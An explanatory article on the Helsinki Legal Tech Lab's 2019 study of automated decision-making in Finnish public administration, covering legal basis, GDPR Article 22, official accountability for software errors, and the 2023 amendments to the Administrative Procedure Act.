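# "Algorithm as a decision-maker?": the Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's 2019 study of automated decisions in Finnish public administration

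## The study: who asked for it, how it was made and what it means by an algorithmic decision

*Algoritmi päätöksentekijänä?* ("Algorithm as a decision-maker?") is a 147-page legal study of automated decisions in Finnish public administration. Riikka Koulu, Beata Mäihäniemi, Vesa Kyyrönen, Jenni Hakkarainen and Kalle Markkanen wrote it in Finnish, and the Prime Minister's Office published it on 25 June 2019 as number 2019:44 in the government's research series. It examines citizens' legal position when software processes their applications or tax matters, with or without an official's involvement. Koulu and colleagues found no categorical legal bar to such software. They also concluded that reinterpreting existing law and relying on agencies' internal guidelines would not solve the basic problems, and they recommended regulation by statute and a structured review of each system's effects.

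The researchers wrote the study for the government, not for Parliament's Committee for the Future. The committee has its own technology studies, which it lists in *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 5/2018 vp* (2018), its opinion on the European Commission's AI plans. The conclusions are the researchers' own, not an official position of the government or the University of Helsinki.

Koulu led the project and directs the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab, an interdisciplinary research hub at the Faculty of Law that started in November 2016 as a non-profit pilot project. In the lab's founding agenda, *Law and Digitalization* (2017), Koulu, Kallio and Hakkarainen complained of a severe lack of unbiased information about what digital technology does to law, and they planned to take on commissioned studies, including policy recommendations for the public sector. The 2019 study is one such commission.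 Koulu completed a doctorate on procedural law and technological change in 2016, and the University of Helsinki now lists Koulu as associate professor in the social and legal implications of AI. Of the co-authors, Mäihäniemi handled the international comparison and the questions about data, and Kyyrönen handled responsibility and good administration.

### The commission

The project goes back to a call for proposals of 2 October 2017. Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government had made "digitalisation, experiments and deregulation" one of the five priorities of its programme, with digital public services as an aim under that heading. In the call, the government wanted to know how authorities could use software robots and AI in their decision processes under existing statutes, and which statutes needed amending. The researchers handed over an interim report in spring 2018 and built part of the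 final text on it. They had five questions to answer:

1. What have other countries studied, tried or planned in regulating AI and robotics in public administration?
2. What possibilities and obstacles does Finnish legislation contain for software robots and AI in the work of authorities?
3. Which changes to the law would promote their use?
4. What is the legal position of a software robot or an AI system in questions of responsibility, such as official accountability and wrong decisions?
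5. How can authorities safeguard fundamental rights and good administration when they use such systems?

Finland's constitution guarantees good administration, which means an authority must handle a person's case properly, hear that person, give reasons for its decision and allow an appeal. Under official accountability (*virkavastuu*), officials are personally liable for their official acts. An official who breaks the law in office can face criminal charges, a claim for compensation or disciplinary measures. The fourth question was substantive because a program cannot be prosecuted or dismissed.

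The third question is about the obstacles to more automation, which presupposes that more automation is the goal. Koulu and colleagues did not fully accept that premise. They write in their conclusions that efficiency alone cannot justify adding algorithmic systems to the administration.

The researchers described the problems raised by three of the government's five questions but did not resolve them. They report that no unambiguous answer is possible on responsibility or good administration, the two questions that matter most to a person who has received a wrong decision. For AI applications in particular, they found the law on responsibility unclear and in need of basic research. For the same reasons, they declined to draft detailed amendments.

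### Method and scope

Most of the study is doctrinal legal research. The researchers read statutes, preparatory documents, court rulings and legal literature to establish what the law in force requires. For the international comparison, they combined database searches with information from colleagues in the countries concerned. They do not present either body of material as exhaustive.

The original plan covered nine statutes or groups of statutes, but the project's steering group soon narrowed it. On 28 March 2018 the group removed the Archives Act, the act on electronic services, the legislation on public registers and all but one section of the Act on the Openness of Government Activities (the general law on access to official documents). In April it also removed the decree on information security and a pending law on information management. The analysis then centred on the Constitution,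 the Administrative Procedure Act (the general law on how authorities handle cases) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Some of these omissions were sensible, since Parliament was still rewriting the rules on information management and passed the new act only in March 2019. Leaving out most of the Openness Act was a more serious omission, because a person who wants to see the rules or source code behind a decision would have to start with that act. Three of the authors, Hakkarainen, Koulu and Markkanen, returned to public access to source code a year later in *Läpinäkyvät algoritmit?* (2020).

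Statutes contain little about how agencies build and run their software, so the researchers also talked to people who do that work. In 2018 they held four informal workshops: one with Kela, the national benefits agency; one with the Ministry of Justice's AIPA project, which was building a digital case system for prosecutors and courts; and two with the Immigration Service, which made 104,000 decisions in 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Each workshop had three to twelve participants, including IT staff and lawyers.

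The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who were legal scholars, state officials and representatives of software suppliers. The interviews lasted 60 to 180 minutes and followed a loose list of questions, including whether the organisation had named a person responsible for each automated system. The researchers borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously, learn what the others think and may then change their minds. They confronted each expert with opposing views from earlier interviews. There were usually two rounds, but the researchers skipped a further round when it seemed plainly unnecessary. Some exchanges were by email.

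This evidence is thin. The agencies chose their own workshop participants, and the interviewees came from the networks of the people running the project and its steering group. The researchers did not record the interviews, so the only record is their personal notes, which nobody else can check. They rightly use the material only to locate problems and build examples, and draw no legal conclusions from it.

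The panel also did not include people subject to the decisions. The study relied for their views on an online survey from a sister project on ethics and public acceptance, *Tekoäly viranomaistoiminnassa* (2019), by Koivisto, Leikas and colleagues. When Finland later drafted general legislation on automated decisions, two researchers who read all the statements submitted during the drafting also found citizens' views "conspicuously absent", according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*.

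### What officials and experts reported

These conversations showed that authorities regarded algorithmic systems mainly as internal tools for organising work. Experts who had taken part in such projects recalled hardly any discussion of whether the administration was acting lawfully or what good administration required. Project teams made technical choices case by case, as problems came up, even when those choices affected citizens' rights. Participants blamed this partly on a lack of central guidance. They also complained that authorities exchange data badly, and expected the shortage of data to hold back AI systems in particular.

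With no common rules, agencies had started to make their own. Under one rule, software granted applications that could be approved in full, while every refusal went to a human official. Other practices were to automate renewal applications, to let citizens opt out, and to treat software developers as the "presenters" of a case. In Finnish procedure, the presenter is the official who prepares a matter and proposes a decision. These rules were part of internal instructions and office culture, so a citizen reading the statutes would not find them.

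Ten interviews and four workshops cannot show how common any of this was, and Koulu and colleagues left a proper survey to later research. Other evidence supports the study's findings, though. In a consultation response on the planned legislation, Koulu and Koivisto (2020) describe information systems entering the administration gradually over decades, largely outside debate on legal policy. Koulu also co-wrote the study, so this is weak corroboration. Stronger evidence comes from Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee and the country's supreme overseers of legality, who found, according to the University of Helsinki, that automated procedures several authorities had used for years lacked a legal basis. This is what one would expect if project teams seldom raised the question of legal basis.

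### Rules, patterns and discretion

Rule-based automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as granting a student the allowance if they are enrolled and earn less than the limit. It includes software robots, which are programs that operate an agency's existing office systems as a clerk would, so nobody has to rebuild those systems. A learned system gets its behaviour from patterns in training data, and no programmer writes down the rule it applies. Koulu and colleagues mostly call learned systems AI.

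The distinction matters legally because written rules are easier to trace. A lawyer can in principle follow them from the facts of a case to the result. With a learned system, it is harder to establish what caused the result, which matters when someone has to answer for an error. The authors warn against relying too heavily on this distinction, because many products mix the two techniques, and a set of written rules with enough branches can become as hard to follow in practice as a trained model.

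Discretion is the room the law gives an official to weigh the circumstances of a single case. An official has almost none in the allowance example but a great deal when deciding whether to take a child into care. Earlier Finnish research on automation had drawn the boundary roughly here, between routine mass decisions and cases that need weighing. Koulu and colleagues keep the distinction but doubt that anyone can always sort types of decision in advance.

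Citing the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, the researchers wrote that AI could do little in a decision beyond predicting probabilities. It could not produce data, weigh the decision or carry it out. They presented this as the prevailing view in the literature at the time. That view is now only of historical interest, because current AI agents gather material, choose between courses of action and carry out long tasks in other programs with no person between the steps. This technical change does not settle whether the law allows an authority to hand over discretion.

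### With or without a human

"Algorithm as a decision-maker?" defines its central term, algorithmic decision-making, inconsistently. The glossary entry first defines it as a decision that a technological application makes "without human participation", but a few lines later it includes applications that only produce information, which an official then analyses and acts on.

The study's two examples show the difficulty. The Immigration Service's mostly rule-based automation of citizenship decisions fits the strict wording wherever the software decides a case alone. The second example is a hypothetical system that would use health and social records to predict which children will become clients of child protection. It falls outside the strict wording because it would only estimate risk, and somebody would still have to decide what to do about the family.

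The trouble seems to start with data protection law. "Algorithm as a decision-maker?" takes its strict wording from a European Commission page about the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, but the project was broader from the outset. In *Limits, Opportunities and Ethics of AI in the Courts*, slides for a Council of Europe meeting in September 2018, Koulu (2018) listed the project's objects as "autonomous decision making, decision support, customer service". Customer service covers the chat assistants that Kela and the Immigration Service introduced in 2018, which give advice but make no decisions.

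The broad reading is the better one because decision support and decision-making can be hard to tell apart, as when a system drafts a decision from a citizen's online application and an official approves it. Koulu and colleagues expect the distinction to blur further as systems become more autonomous, so they hold support tools to the same standard of good administration. The drawback is that "algorithmic decision" then covers both a program that grants a benefit overnight and a risk score on an official's screen, while rules written for fully automatic decisions may apply only to the first. Much depends on what the official actually does, which the definition doesn't help establish.

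### The life cycle of a system

"Algorithm as a decision-maker?" organises the legal problems using a model that Koulu published in 2018. The model divides a system's life cycle into design, implementation, deployment, and maintenance and monitoring, and places each legal problem at the stage where it arises. The cycle starts when an authority plans and specifies the system and lasts as long as anyone maintains it.

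Timing matters in procurement because a private supplier may keep the source code as a trade secret, and the agency may then be unable to explain to a citizen how the system reached its result. The agency can avoid this by developing the software itself or by writing access to the code into the contract, but it has to do so early. Whether a citizen can appeal effectively against a wrong decision is a separate problem that arises once the system is in use.

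In June 2018, for example, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin criticised the Tax Administration over an automatically generated request for clarification. The letter listed only the agency's general service numbers, and the taxpayer received a punitive tax increase despite having sent the further information. Someone had decided what the letter would contain long before this taxpayer received it, and the failure to give proper advice came to light only once the letter was in use.

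Koulu and colleagues limit their legal analysis to the stage of use and keep it general. This fits poorly with the life-cycle model, because they say many of the faults arise earlier, when an authority specifies or buys a system. Hakkarainen and colleagues returned to the life cycle in a 2020 article, which discusses it alongside open source code.

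## Which decisions may be automated, and on what legal basis

### A child's citizenship

Koulu and colleagues illustrate rule-based automation with a married couple who want Finnish citizenship for their child, who was born abroad. One spouse is a Finnish citizen and the child's biological parent, with paternity confirmed in Finland. The other is not Finnish and submits the application and attachments through the Immigration Service's online system. Software checks the legal conditions as a series of yes-or-no questions. If the information meets every condition, the system grants citizenship without an official handling the application. Otherwise, an official examines the case and makes the decision.

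The decision requires hardly any judgement, because nationality, marriage and paternity are matters of record. The information comes from the applicant, the Immigration Service's files and other authorities' registers, which can be out of date. The software can therefore apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong result. It grants the application without any human review if a data error makes the child look eligible, whereas an official sees the case and may notice the error if the child looks ineligible.

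Sending failed applications to an official also means that the software never has to generate reasons for a refusal. The study is not quite consistent on whether the agency may let software decide the rest. Koulu and colleagues first write that the Nationality Act and the general procedural laws make the automated decision possible. Some pages later they observe that the Administrative Procedure Act has no general rule on automated decisions, and ask whether it needs one.

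### Discretion as the limit

Jorma Kuopus wrote the first extensive Finnish study of automation in administration, a 1988 dissertation on automated taxation. Kuopus separated quantitative decisions, which authorities make in large numbers based on figures, from qualitative ones, which call for human and legal judgement. Kuopus thought computers could take over the first kind but opposed automating the second, which formed the core of legal decision-making. This view was common at the time and rested partly on the limits of 1980s computers.

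About twenty years later, Tomi Voutilainen replaced the two classes with a scale of structured, semi-structured and unstructured decisions. The less structure a decision has, the more discretion it leaves to the authority. The citizenship example belongs at the structured end. Voutilainen thought most administrative decisions were structured or semi-structured and authorities could automate them wholly or in part, while unstructured decisions allowed very little automation. His scale is more useful than Kuopus's division because one decision can contain both routine steps and a step that needs judgement.

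The limit is partly technical, because written rules cannot cover unforeseen circumstances. Koulu and colleagues accept that machine-learning systems may handle such cases better, so the older Finnish research, which dealt with rule-based software, does not directly apply to them. The limit also has a legal reason, which remains even if the technology improves. The more discretion a decision involves, the greater the risk that automating it will compromise equal treatment, proportionality or objectivity, all of which the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

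Koulu and colleagues think an authority can manage most discretion by deciding beforehand which factors count and how heavily, so they do not treat discretion as an absolute bar to automation. They then ask who sets those weights, who programs them and who supervises the result. A more basic problem is that weights fixed in advance cannot account for a circumstance that nobody listed, so the authority has replaced discretion with a more detailed rule. That may be acceptable for a small fee, but it still changes what the law gives the applicant.

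How much a mistake in an automated decision matters depends on whether it can be undone. An authority can usually correct a wrong benefit decision. In a 2006 case (KHO 2006:21), a system error left an application for an internet domain name unprocessed, and the name went automatically to another applicant. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the communications authority's decisions and sent the matter back. But wrongly removing someone from the country or taking a child into care can do harm that a later ruling cannot repair.

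Koulu and colleagues propose two ways to legislate. Parliament could follow Germany and forbid automating any decision that involves discretion. Or it could allow automation in precisely defined matters with minor legal effects, even if part of the decision calls for discretion. They lean cautiously towards the second, because good administration also includes prompt handling, which a total ban would not help. They concede that "minor" has no clear definition and that the same decision can affect two people very differently.

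### The argument for a statute

The argument for legislation starts from section 2 of the Constitution, which requires the exercise of public power to have a basis in law. Deciding who becomes a citizen is an exercise of public power, whether an official or a program does it. Koulu and colleagues suggest that designing the system may also be one, because the people who write its rules determine how the law will apply to every later applicant.

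The next premise is that existing law did not cover automated decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act had no general provision on them, and the rules that did exist were scattered across special legislation. Agencies' internal guidelines could not fill the gap, because they are not law and each agency writes them from its own point of view. Koulu and colleagues conclude that Parliament has to legislate.

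In a 2004 opinion on a bill about extracting soil and gravel, Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee required a statute to settle the main points of data protection, such as which authorities maintain an information system. "Algorithm as a decision-maker?" argues that if even these matters need a statute, so does a change in how authorities decide on people's rights and duties.

Automating citizenship decisions arguably requires a new statute, even though the Nationality Act already gave the Immigration Service the power to grant citizenship. A change of tools alone would not require one, but procedural law assumes a human official, so replacing the official changes the decision process. This argument is convincing where the law relies on an official's judgement or personal liability. It is weaker for a grant that follows mechanically from the Nationality Act, where EU data protection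 law provides the better argument.

Koulu and colleagues also cite the sister project's survey of 1,031 people, in which 81 per cent said they would feel more positive about authorities using more AI if there were clear instructions and limits. The researchers read this as support for a basis in law. But an agency could issue "instructions" by itself, so the survey does not show a demand for statutes in particular.

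### How other countries had legislated

Sweden's new general administrative act took effect on 1 July 2018. Under section 28, one official may make a decision, several may make it together, or an authority may make it automatically. The section sets no conditions for automation. Swedish special legislation can be much more exact, as with the congestion tax. Cameras in Stockholm and Gothenburg photograph passing number plates, and the Transport Agency identifies each vehicle and bills its owner. The tax falls due when fixed conditions are met, so the decision involves no discretion. The congestion tax act also assigns corrections to the tax authority and appeals to an administrative court.

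Germany is stricter. Section 35a of its administrative procedure act, in force since January 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Separate provisions on taxation and social benefits permit such decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. In practice, these rules still allow a good deal of automation.

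Norway has used automation in housing benefit decisions since 1973. Its general administrative act has no special provision on automation and applies to automated decisions as it does to others. Denmark has no general rule on automation either, but some of its special laws deal with it. For example, Danish authorities may collect public debts through fully automated decisions, and software decides student grants by combining the application with tax and education records.

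Norway had automated benefit decisions for 45 years under ordinary administrative law, which counts against the view that automation needs a statute of its own. Finland could not necessarily do the same, because the Finnish Constitution sets its own requirements for legislation. But Koulu and colleagues cite their comparison of national laws as grounds for recommending a separate statute, and Norway's example shows that the comparison is not enough to support that recommendation on its own. They compared what the laws permit and hardly looked at how applicants fared under them.

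Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg, who led a Swedish government inquiry that reported in 2018, concluded that missing rules and unpredictable interpretation can slow digitalisation, just as legal prohibitions can. A clear statute would therefore also help an agency that wants to automate.

### Article 22 and the official who signs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law permits the decision and protects the person's rights.

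The first two exceptions, contract and consent, are of little use to an authority. Citizenship, for example, is not granted by contract, and Finland's Constitutional Law Committee has been very wary of consent as a ground for interfering with fundamental rights. An authority that wants to fully automate decisions about individuals therefore needs a law that permits this and contains safeguards, whether or not one accepts the constitutional argument. Koulu and colleagues are unimpressed by this protection and say the prohibition can be criticised as nominal because a state has several ways round it.

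"Algorithm as a decision-maker?" also asks whether the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) lets a person insist that a human make the first decision, or only that a human review it. The first reading would make large-scale automation difficult. But Article 22(3) expressly covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. When a statute permits the automation, that statute must lay down suitable safeguards, so Finland's Parliament had more freedom to choose them than the study suggests.

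According to the interviews, some agencies sent automated decisions in bulk to designated people for signature. Koulu and colleagues give two answers on whether this is enough to avoid Article 22. In one passage they write that no practice has yet developed on mass approval. A few pages later they follow guidance from Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, under which a decision remains automated if a person merely signs it without going through the grounds. The second answer is better, because otherwise any agency could avoid the article by having someone sign decisions without reviewing them.

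The EU Court of Justice addressed a related question in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders, one of which refused someone a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

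SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it does not directly settle whether the article covers decisions that an official approves in bulk, but its reasoning suggests that the article does cover them. The Court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, and the score fell within the article even though the lender formally made a separate decision. An official's signature should make even less difference if the official has not read the file.

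### The recommended legislation

Koulu and colleagues recommend a coherent, technology-neutral strategy that combines general and special legislation. The Administrative Procedure Act would recognise automated decision-making as a distinct way of deciding cases, and special laws would fit the rules to each type of decision. They wanted both levels because special laws had produced the scattered rules they complained about, and a general rule might not be enough by itself. They raised this doubt about Estonia, which was then preparing a general law on AI and robotics.

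A "technology-neutral" law is not tied to a particular technique. Koulu and colleagues nevertheless advise authorities to expand rule-based automation first, because its effects are easier to foresee. Legislation can be neutral while authorities are cautious about what they buy. However, neutrality is harder to maintain when drafting detailed conditions. A statute that requires an authority to know its decision rules beforehand favours written rules over learned patterns, even if it mentions neither.

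### What Parliament enacted in 2023

On 20 November 2019, five months after the study came out, Deputy Ombudsman Sakslin issued a further decision on automated taxation (EOAK/3379/2018), which she later summarised in a consultation response, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausunto* (2022). Sakslin found it regrettable that the Tax Administration had widely introduced automated procedures without a proper legal analysis. She also called for the need for rules across public administration to be examined without delay.

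The Constitutional Law Committee wanted the same examination. It urged the government to start at once and considered it necessary to hold back new proposals on automated decisions for individual branches of administration in the meantime. This ruled out the piecemeal approach that Koulu and colleagues had criticised. The agreement is not evidence that the study influenced the committee or the Ombudsman, who were dealing with their own cases and bills.

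Drafting took until September 2022, when the government sent Parliament its bill, *HE 145/2022 vp* (Suomen hallitus, 2022). One purpose was to create the national legal basis that the GDPR requires. The bill also amended the Land Code so that the National Land Survey could continue making automated decisions. An administrative court supported the bill, telling Parliament's Administration Committee that legislation was justified because many authorities had already automated their handling of cases (Hallinto-oikeus, 2022).

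Parliament passed the laws on 23 February 2023, and Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* contains the adopted text. The new chapter 8 b of the Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 May 2023, four months later than the government had planned. Under section 53 e, published in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case discretion, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law and from prior consideration.

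Discretionary decisions therefore cannot be fully automated, but software may finish a case after a person has dealt with the discretionary part. This suits Voutilainen's semi-structured decisions well. For instance, an official could judge whether an applicant had a good excuse for applying late, and software could then calculate the benefit. Parliament did not adopt the more permissive option that Koulu and colleagues had considered, an exception for discretionary matters with minor effects.

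Section 53 e does not mention AI or machine learning, but its requirement for processing rules appears to exclude a learned system from making the decision, because nobody derives such a system's rules from the law. The section is less clear about earlier stages. Its wording does not expressly forbid an authority from using a learned system to sort incoming applications and then deciding them by written rules.

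Chapter 8 b of the act applies when an authority decides a case without a natural person "checking and approving" the decision. Someone who signs a batch of decisions unread has approved them but not checked them, so on an ordinary reading those decisions are automated and must meet the chapter's conditions.

Finland's rule resembles Germany's on discretion but is looser on legal basis. In Germany a further provision has to permit each use, whereas a Finnish authority can rely on the general rule and formally decide to introduce the automation, under conditions in the Information Management Act. Koulu and colleagues had wanted the legislature to define the acceptable uses, but under the 2023 act Parliament sets only the conditions, and the authority chooses which decisions to automate. This is still a large improvement on internal guidelines, because the conditions now bind every authority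 and anyone can read them.

The citizenship example would meet the conditions if the Nationality Act leaves the authority no discretion. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires that a person can ask for a free review by a human, but makes an exception where the authority grants a request that concerns no other party. Parliament allowed 18 months for automation already in use to meet the review requirements, but the limit on discretion and the requirement for written rules applied from the first day.

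The government was preparing special legislation alongside the general act. In August 2022 it circulated a draft on reviews of the Immigration Service's automated decisions, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle Maahanmuuttoviraston automaattisen päätöksenteon oikaisuvaatimusta koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*. The draft would have amended the Nationality Act and the Aliens Act, among others, so that the agency could decide cases automatically.

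A separate draft for the Tax Administration would have gone further than the general act by letting software impose penalties and decide requests for review, which section 53 e forbids unless another law makes an exception. Sakslin, who handles tax matters at the Ombudsman's office, responded to the draft in Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies' *Lausunto* (2022) and again referred to the 2019 decision. The draft kept the general conditions, so software could impose a penalty only where the case needed no individual discretion or an official had already exercised it. A human would therefore still have to consider a taxpayer's unusual excuse.

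## Who is responsible for an automated decision

A statute that permits automated decisions does not by itself settle who is responsible for a wrong one. Section 118 of the Constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. A presenter, the official who proposes a decision for someone else to make, is also responsible for that decision unless they record a dissent. Anyone who is wronged or suffers damage through an official's unlawful act or omission may demand that the official be punished and claim compensation from the official or the public body. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2022) describes this accountability as a control on public power, ultimately meant to strengthen citizens' trust in the administration.

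Koulu and colleagues see a conflict between section 118 and automation, which can be set out as an argument:

1. A person harmed by an unlawful decision has a constitutional right to seek a conviction as well as money.
2. A court can convict only a particular official, who must have acted intentionally or negligently.
3. When software gathers the information, applies the conditions and issues the decision, no official decides the case.
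4. The injured person may therefore have nobody to accuse.

The third premise is true of a single case but not of the system as a whole. Officials chose to automate, drew up the rules and accepted the software, but automation removes the direct link between any of them and one applicant's decision. The Tax Administration makes at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, according to the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion on the 2022 bill (*Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*), so nobody could have considered each one.

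The conclusion also has little effect on compensation, because the injured person can claim it from the public body, which in practice usually pays. But Koulu and colleagues do not think this is enough. They read section 118 as requiring that the injured person be able to find a responsible official or decision-making body, not just a responsible agency. This requirement applies equally to rule-based automation and learned systems.

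### A condition coded wrongly

To find the person at fault, one must first establish what went wrong. Koulu and colleagues distinguish between whether the decision was correct in substance, whether the procedure was correct and whether the information system worked properly. For example, software can reach the right result without giving the applicant a legally required hearing.

"Algorithm as a decision-maker?" traces errors to a single malfunction, wrong data, or a rule that the authority and its supplier wrote badly. A bad rule affects everyone it applies to, but a malfunction may affect only one applicant, as when the communications authority's system failed to process an application for a domain name.

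Suppose a benefits agency must ignore study grants when it calculates income, but its software counts them. The agency refuses benefits to four hundred people before anyone notices. A benefits official wrote the specification, a supplier's programmer turned it into code, and a project manager at the agency accepted the system.

Compensation is the easiest form of liability to apply here. An applicant who fell into debt because of the refusal can claim against the public body without identifying which of the three people made the mistake.

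Criminal liability depends on how the error arose. If an official misread the law and specified the wrong rule, a prosecutor can identify a person and an act, and must then show negligence. If the specification was right but the programmer made a mistake, the agency's staff at most tested too little, and the programmer is not an official. Liability is even harder to establish when the specification was ambiguous, because the agency and the programmer can each reasonably say they did their part properly.

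The agency can take disciplinary measures, such as a warning or dismissal, only against its own staff. It may have a contractual claim against the supplier, but the applicants cannot use that claim to hold anyone to account. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than it first appears, and mainly concerns personal liability for errors to which several people contributed.

A system trained on past cases would make the same error harder to trace, because it would contain no written rule that counts the grant. It might instead have learned that people with study grants seldom qualified. Koulu and colleagues note that even a system's developer may be unable to tell which facts produced a result. If nobody can locate the mistake, it is hard to show that a particular official broke a duty. Collecting the data, maintaining the system and acting on its output may also fall to different organisations,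 so the researchers would assess responsibility separately at each stage.

### Naming the responsible official

One remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible. A 2018 government bill on personal data in immigration administration would have made officials responsible for a decision if they had the actual power and competence to change the technical rule behind it. The Constitutional Law Committee objected that such "indirect" accountability did not satisfy section 118.

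Koulu and colleagues also object that a single official can rarely, if ever, control a whole system, and may not know it well enough to prevent its errors. Kuopus noted this difficulty in 1988. The experts interviewed for the study doubted that criminal liability would work.

In the benefits example, the named official might be a lawyer who cannot read code. Convicting the lawyer for the programmer's mistake would be unfair, and a court should acquit because liability requires intention or negligence. But the applicants would then still have no one to hold responsible. Naming an official is still useful for assigning duties, because that person has a reason to insist on proper testing and can fairly be held responsible for neglecting it. It works much less well for assigning blame for errors that nobody could foresee.

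The researchers prefer to hold a group of officials responsible, with technical experts answering for the technology and lawyers for the legal content. They consider this fairer to each member but concede that the committee's criticism may also apply to a group.

The researchers are more sceptical of a formal board that would decide on the system collectively. Board members answer for every decision they support, so a lawyer who had not voted against the process could be liable for a technical fault. Such boards also usually work outside an agency's daily business and need their own supervision.

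Treating software developers as presenters has a related flaw. A presenter can avoid liability by dissenting from a decision, but a developer never sees the individual cases and so has no chance to dissent.

### Settling the matter by statute

Koulu and colleagues did not commit to any of these arrangements. They recommended a combination of general and special legislation. The Administrative Procedure Act would require a responsible human for every automated system, and special laws would determine how each branch of administration identified that person. Each decision would also state who was responsible for the system's operation and who was responsible for the correctness of the content.

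They also considered a separate act, like the one Parliament passed in 1999 for electronic services. They preferred the Administrative Procedure Act because it regulates how authorities decide cases, which automation changes, whereas electronic services had mostly changed how people communicate with authorities.

A statute can answer the committee's objection by stating explicitly who is responsible, but it cannot make that person understand the system, so the worry about the official's own legal protection remains. How much the statute helps depends on whether a competent official can perform the duties it creates.

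### The official who only confirms

Software can also be used to advise an official, who then makes the decision. Section 118 applies without difficulty in this case, because that official is responsible. Koulu and colleagues say that the official must understand at least the principles of the algorithm, how reliable it is and how much weight to give its output. For a statistical prediction, that could include knowing the relevant thresholds.

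An official may commit a negligent breach of official duty under the Criminal Code by relying on a system without understanding it. The researchers expected agencies to leave guidance on such matters to internal instructions, so an official could follow those instructions and still be personally liable for trusting the software.

The arrangement is weakest when the official approves whatever the software proposes. An extreme case is bulk signing, which some agencies practised. The Administrative Procedure Act did not require a signature, but a signature had traditionally shown who made a decision, and the rules on when one was necessary were scattered and unclear. An official who signs in bulk is named on each decision without having exercised any judgement. In the benefits example, the signatory would have approved 400 wrong refusals, and might not have noticed the errors even after reading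 them if the papers did not show how the software had calculated income.

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, develops this objection into a general criticism of human oversight in EU policy. The European Commission had suggested, for example, that a human should always make the decision to reject a social security application. Koulu cites earlier research showing that people generally supervise automated systems badly. They get bored with routine monitoring, trust the machine too much and stop reacting to frequent alerts. Automation can also make their work harder by taking away the easy tasks and leaving them with monitoring and sudden interventions.

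The article borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Koulu also observes that real decisions move "upstream" to the people who design the system and set its parameters. Lawmakers still find human oversight attractive because it is easy to verify from a log, although the log shows only that someone pressed the button, not whether they thought about the case.

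Koulu reviews other people's research and did not test how Finnish officials handle automated proposals, so the article cannot establish how often their review is only a formality. Koulu also acknowledges that agencies made standardised decisions with little discretion long before they used such software. But the criticism undermines the idea that an official's presence is enough to settle who is responsible. The official needs the authority and competence to change the result, as EU data protection guidance also requires. Arguably, the official also needs enough time to do so.

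### Suppliers and public power

Section 124 of the Constitution allows someone other than an authority to perform a public administrative task only by or under an act of Parliament. The transfer must be necessary and must not endanger fundamental rights, legal protection or good administration. Private parties may not exercise significant public power at all.

Buying software does not alone count as outsourcing under this section. The Constitutional Law Committee has also allowed private companies to do technical work that prepares for the use of significant public power, as long as the work itself involves no such power. Koulu and colleagues doubt that this covers software that decides cases by itself, because the committee described technical work as involving no decision-making power or discretion. If such a system exercises significant public power, the authority must run it itself.

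An algorithm cannot be the outside party that section 124 refers to, but the company that designs, manages or updates it might be. Updates are the hard case, because a supplier whose update changes which applicants qualify has arguably exercised public power that no one formally gave it. Koulu and colleagues found no guidance on this and left the question open.

The closest legal authority cited in the study is a 2014 ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court (KHO 2014:98) about a municipality that bought social and health services from a company. The company's workers held official posts, but the court stressed that the public body also had to direct and supervise them in practice. By the same reasoning, an agency would need to control its supplier's updates in practice, and a contractual right to control them would not be enough.

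### Responsibility under the 2023 legislation

The government's 2022 bill tried to assign responsibility by task. In comments on the draft, Finland's Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2022) explained that the people who carry out the duties in a new chapter 6 a of the Information Management Act could be liable. The Constitutional Law Committee found the proposed chapter "problematically unclear" on official accountability and said it could be passed as an ordinary law only if it were made more precise.

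The text that Eduskunta, the Finnish Parliament, adopted in 2023 requires each authority to document who is responsible for which duties. Applied to the benefits example, the main ones work as follows:

| Duty | When the person could be at fault |
|---|---|
| Check that the documented rules are lawful and approve them | The written rule counts study grants |
| Assure quality before use and when the procedure changes | The written rule is right, but the software departs from it |
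| Monitor quality and handle errors during use | Wrong refusals accumulate and nobody reacts |
| Decide to put the procedure into use | The legal conditions for automation are not met |

The authority must name the people responsible for quality assurance and for monitoring. For at least five years, it must also be able to show which rules were applied in a given case and at what stages a human took part. Employees of a public body who perform these duties can be held criminally liable even if they are not officials, but they cannot be punished by removal from office. The 18-month transition period for existing automation also covered most of these duties.

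This closes much of the gap for rule-based automation. A prosecutor can now compare what the approver or the quality assurer did with a duty written in the act. A competent person can also perform these duties, which partly answers the worry about officials' legal protection. If everyone was careful and the error was unforeseeable, nobody is criminally liable, but that is also true when a careful official makes a mistake by hand.

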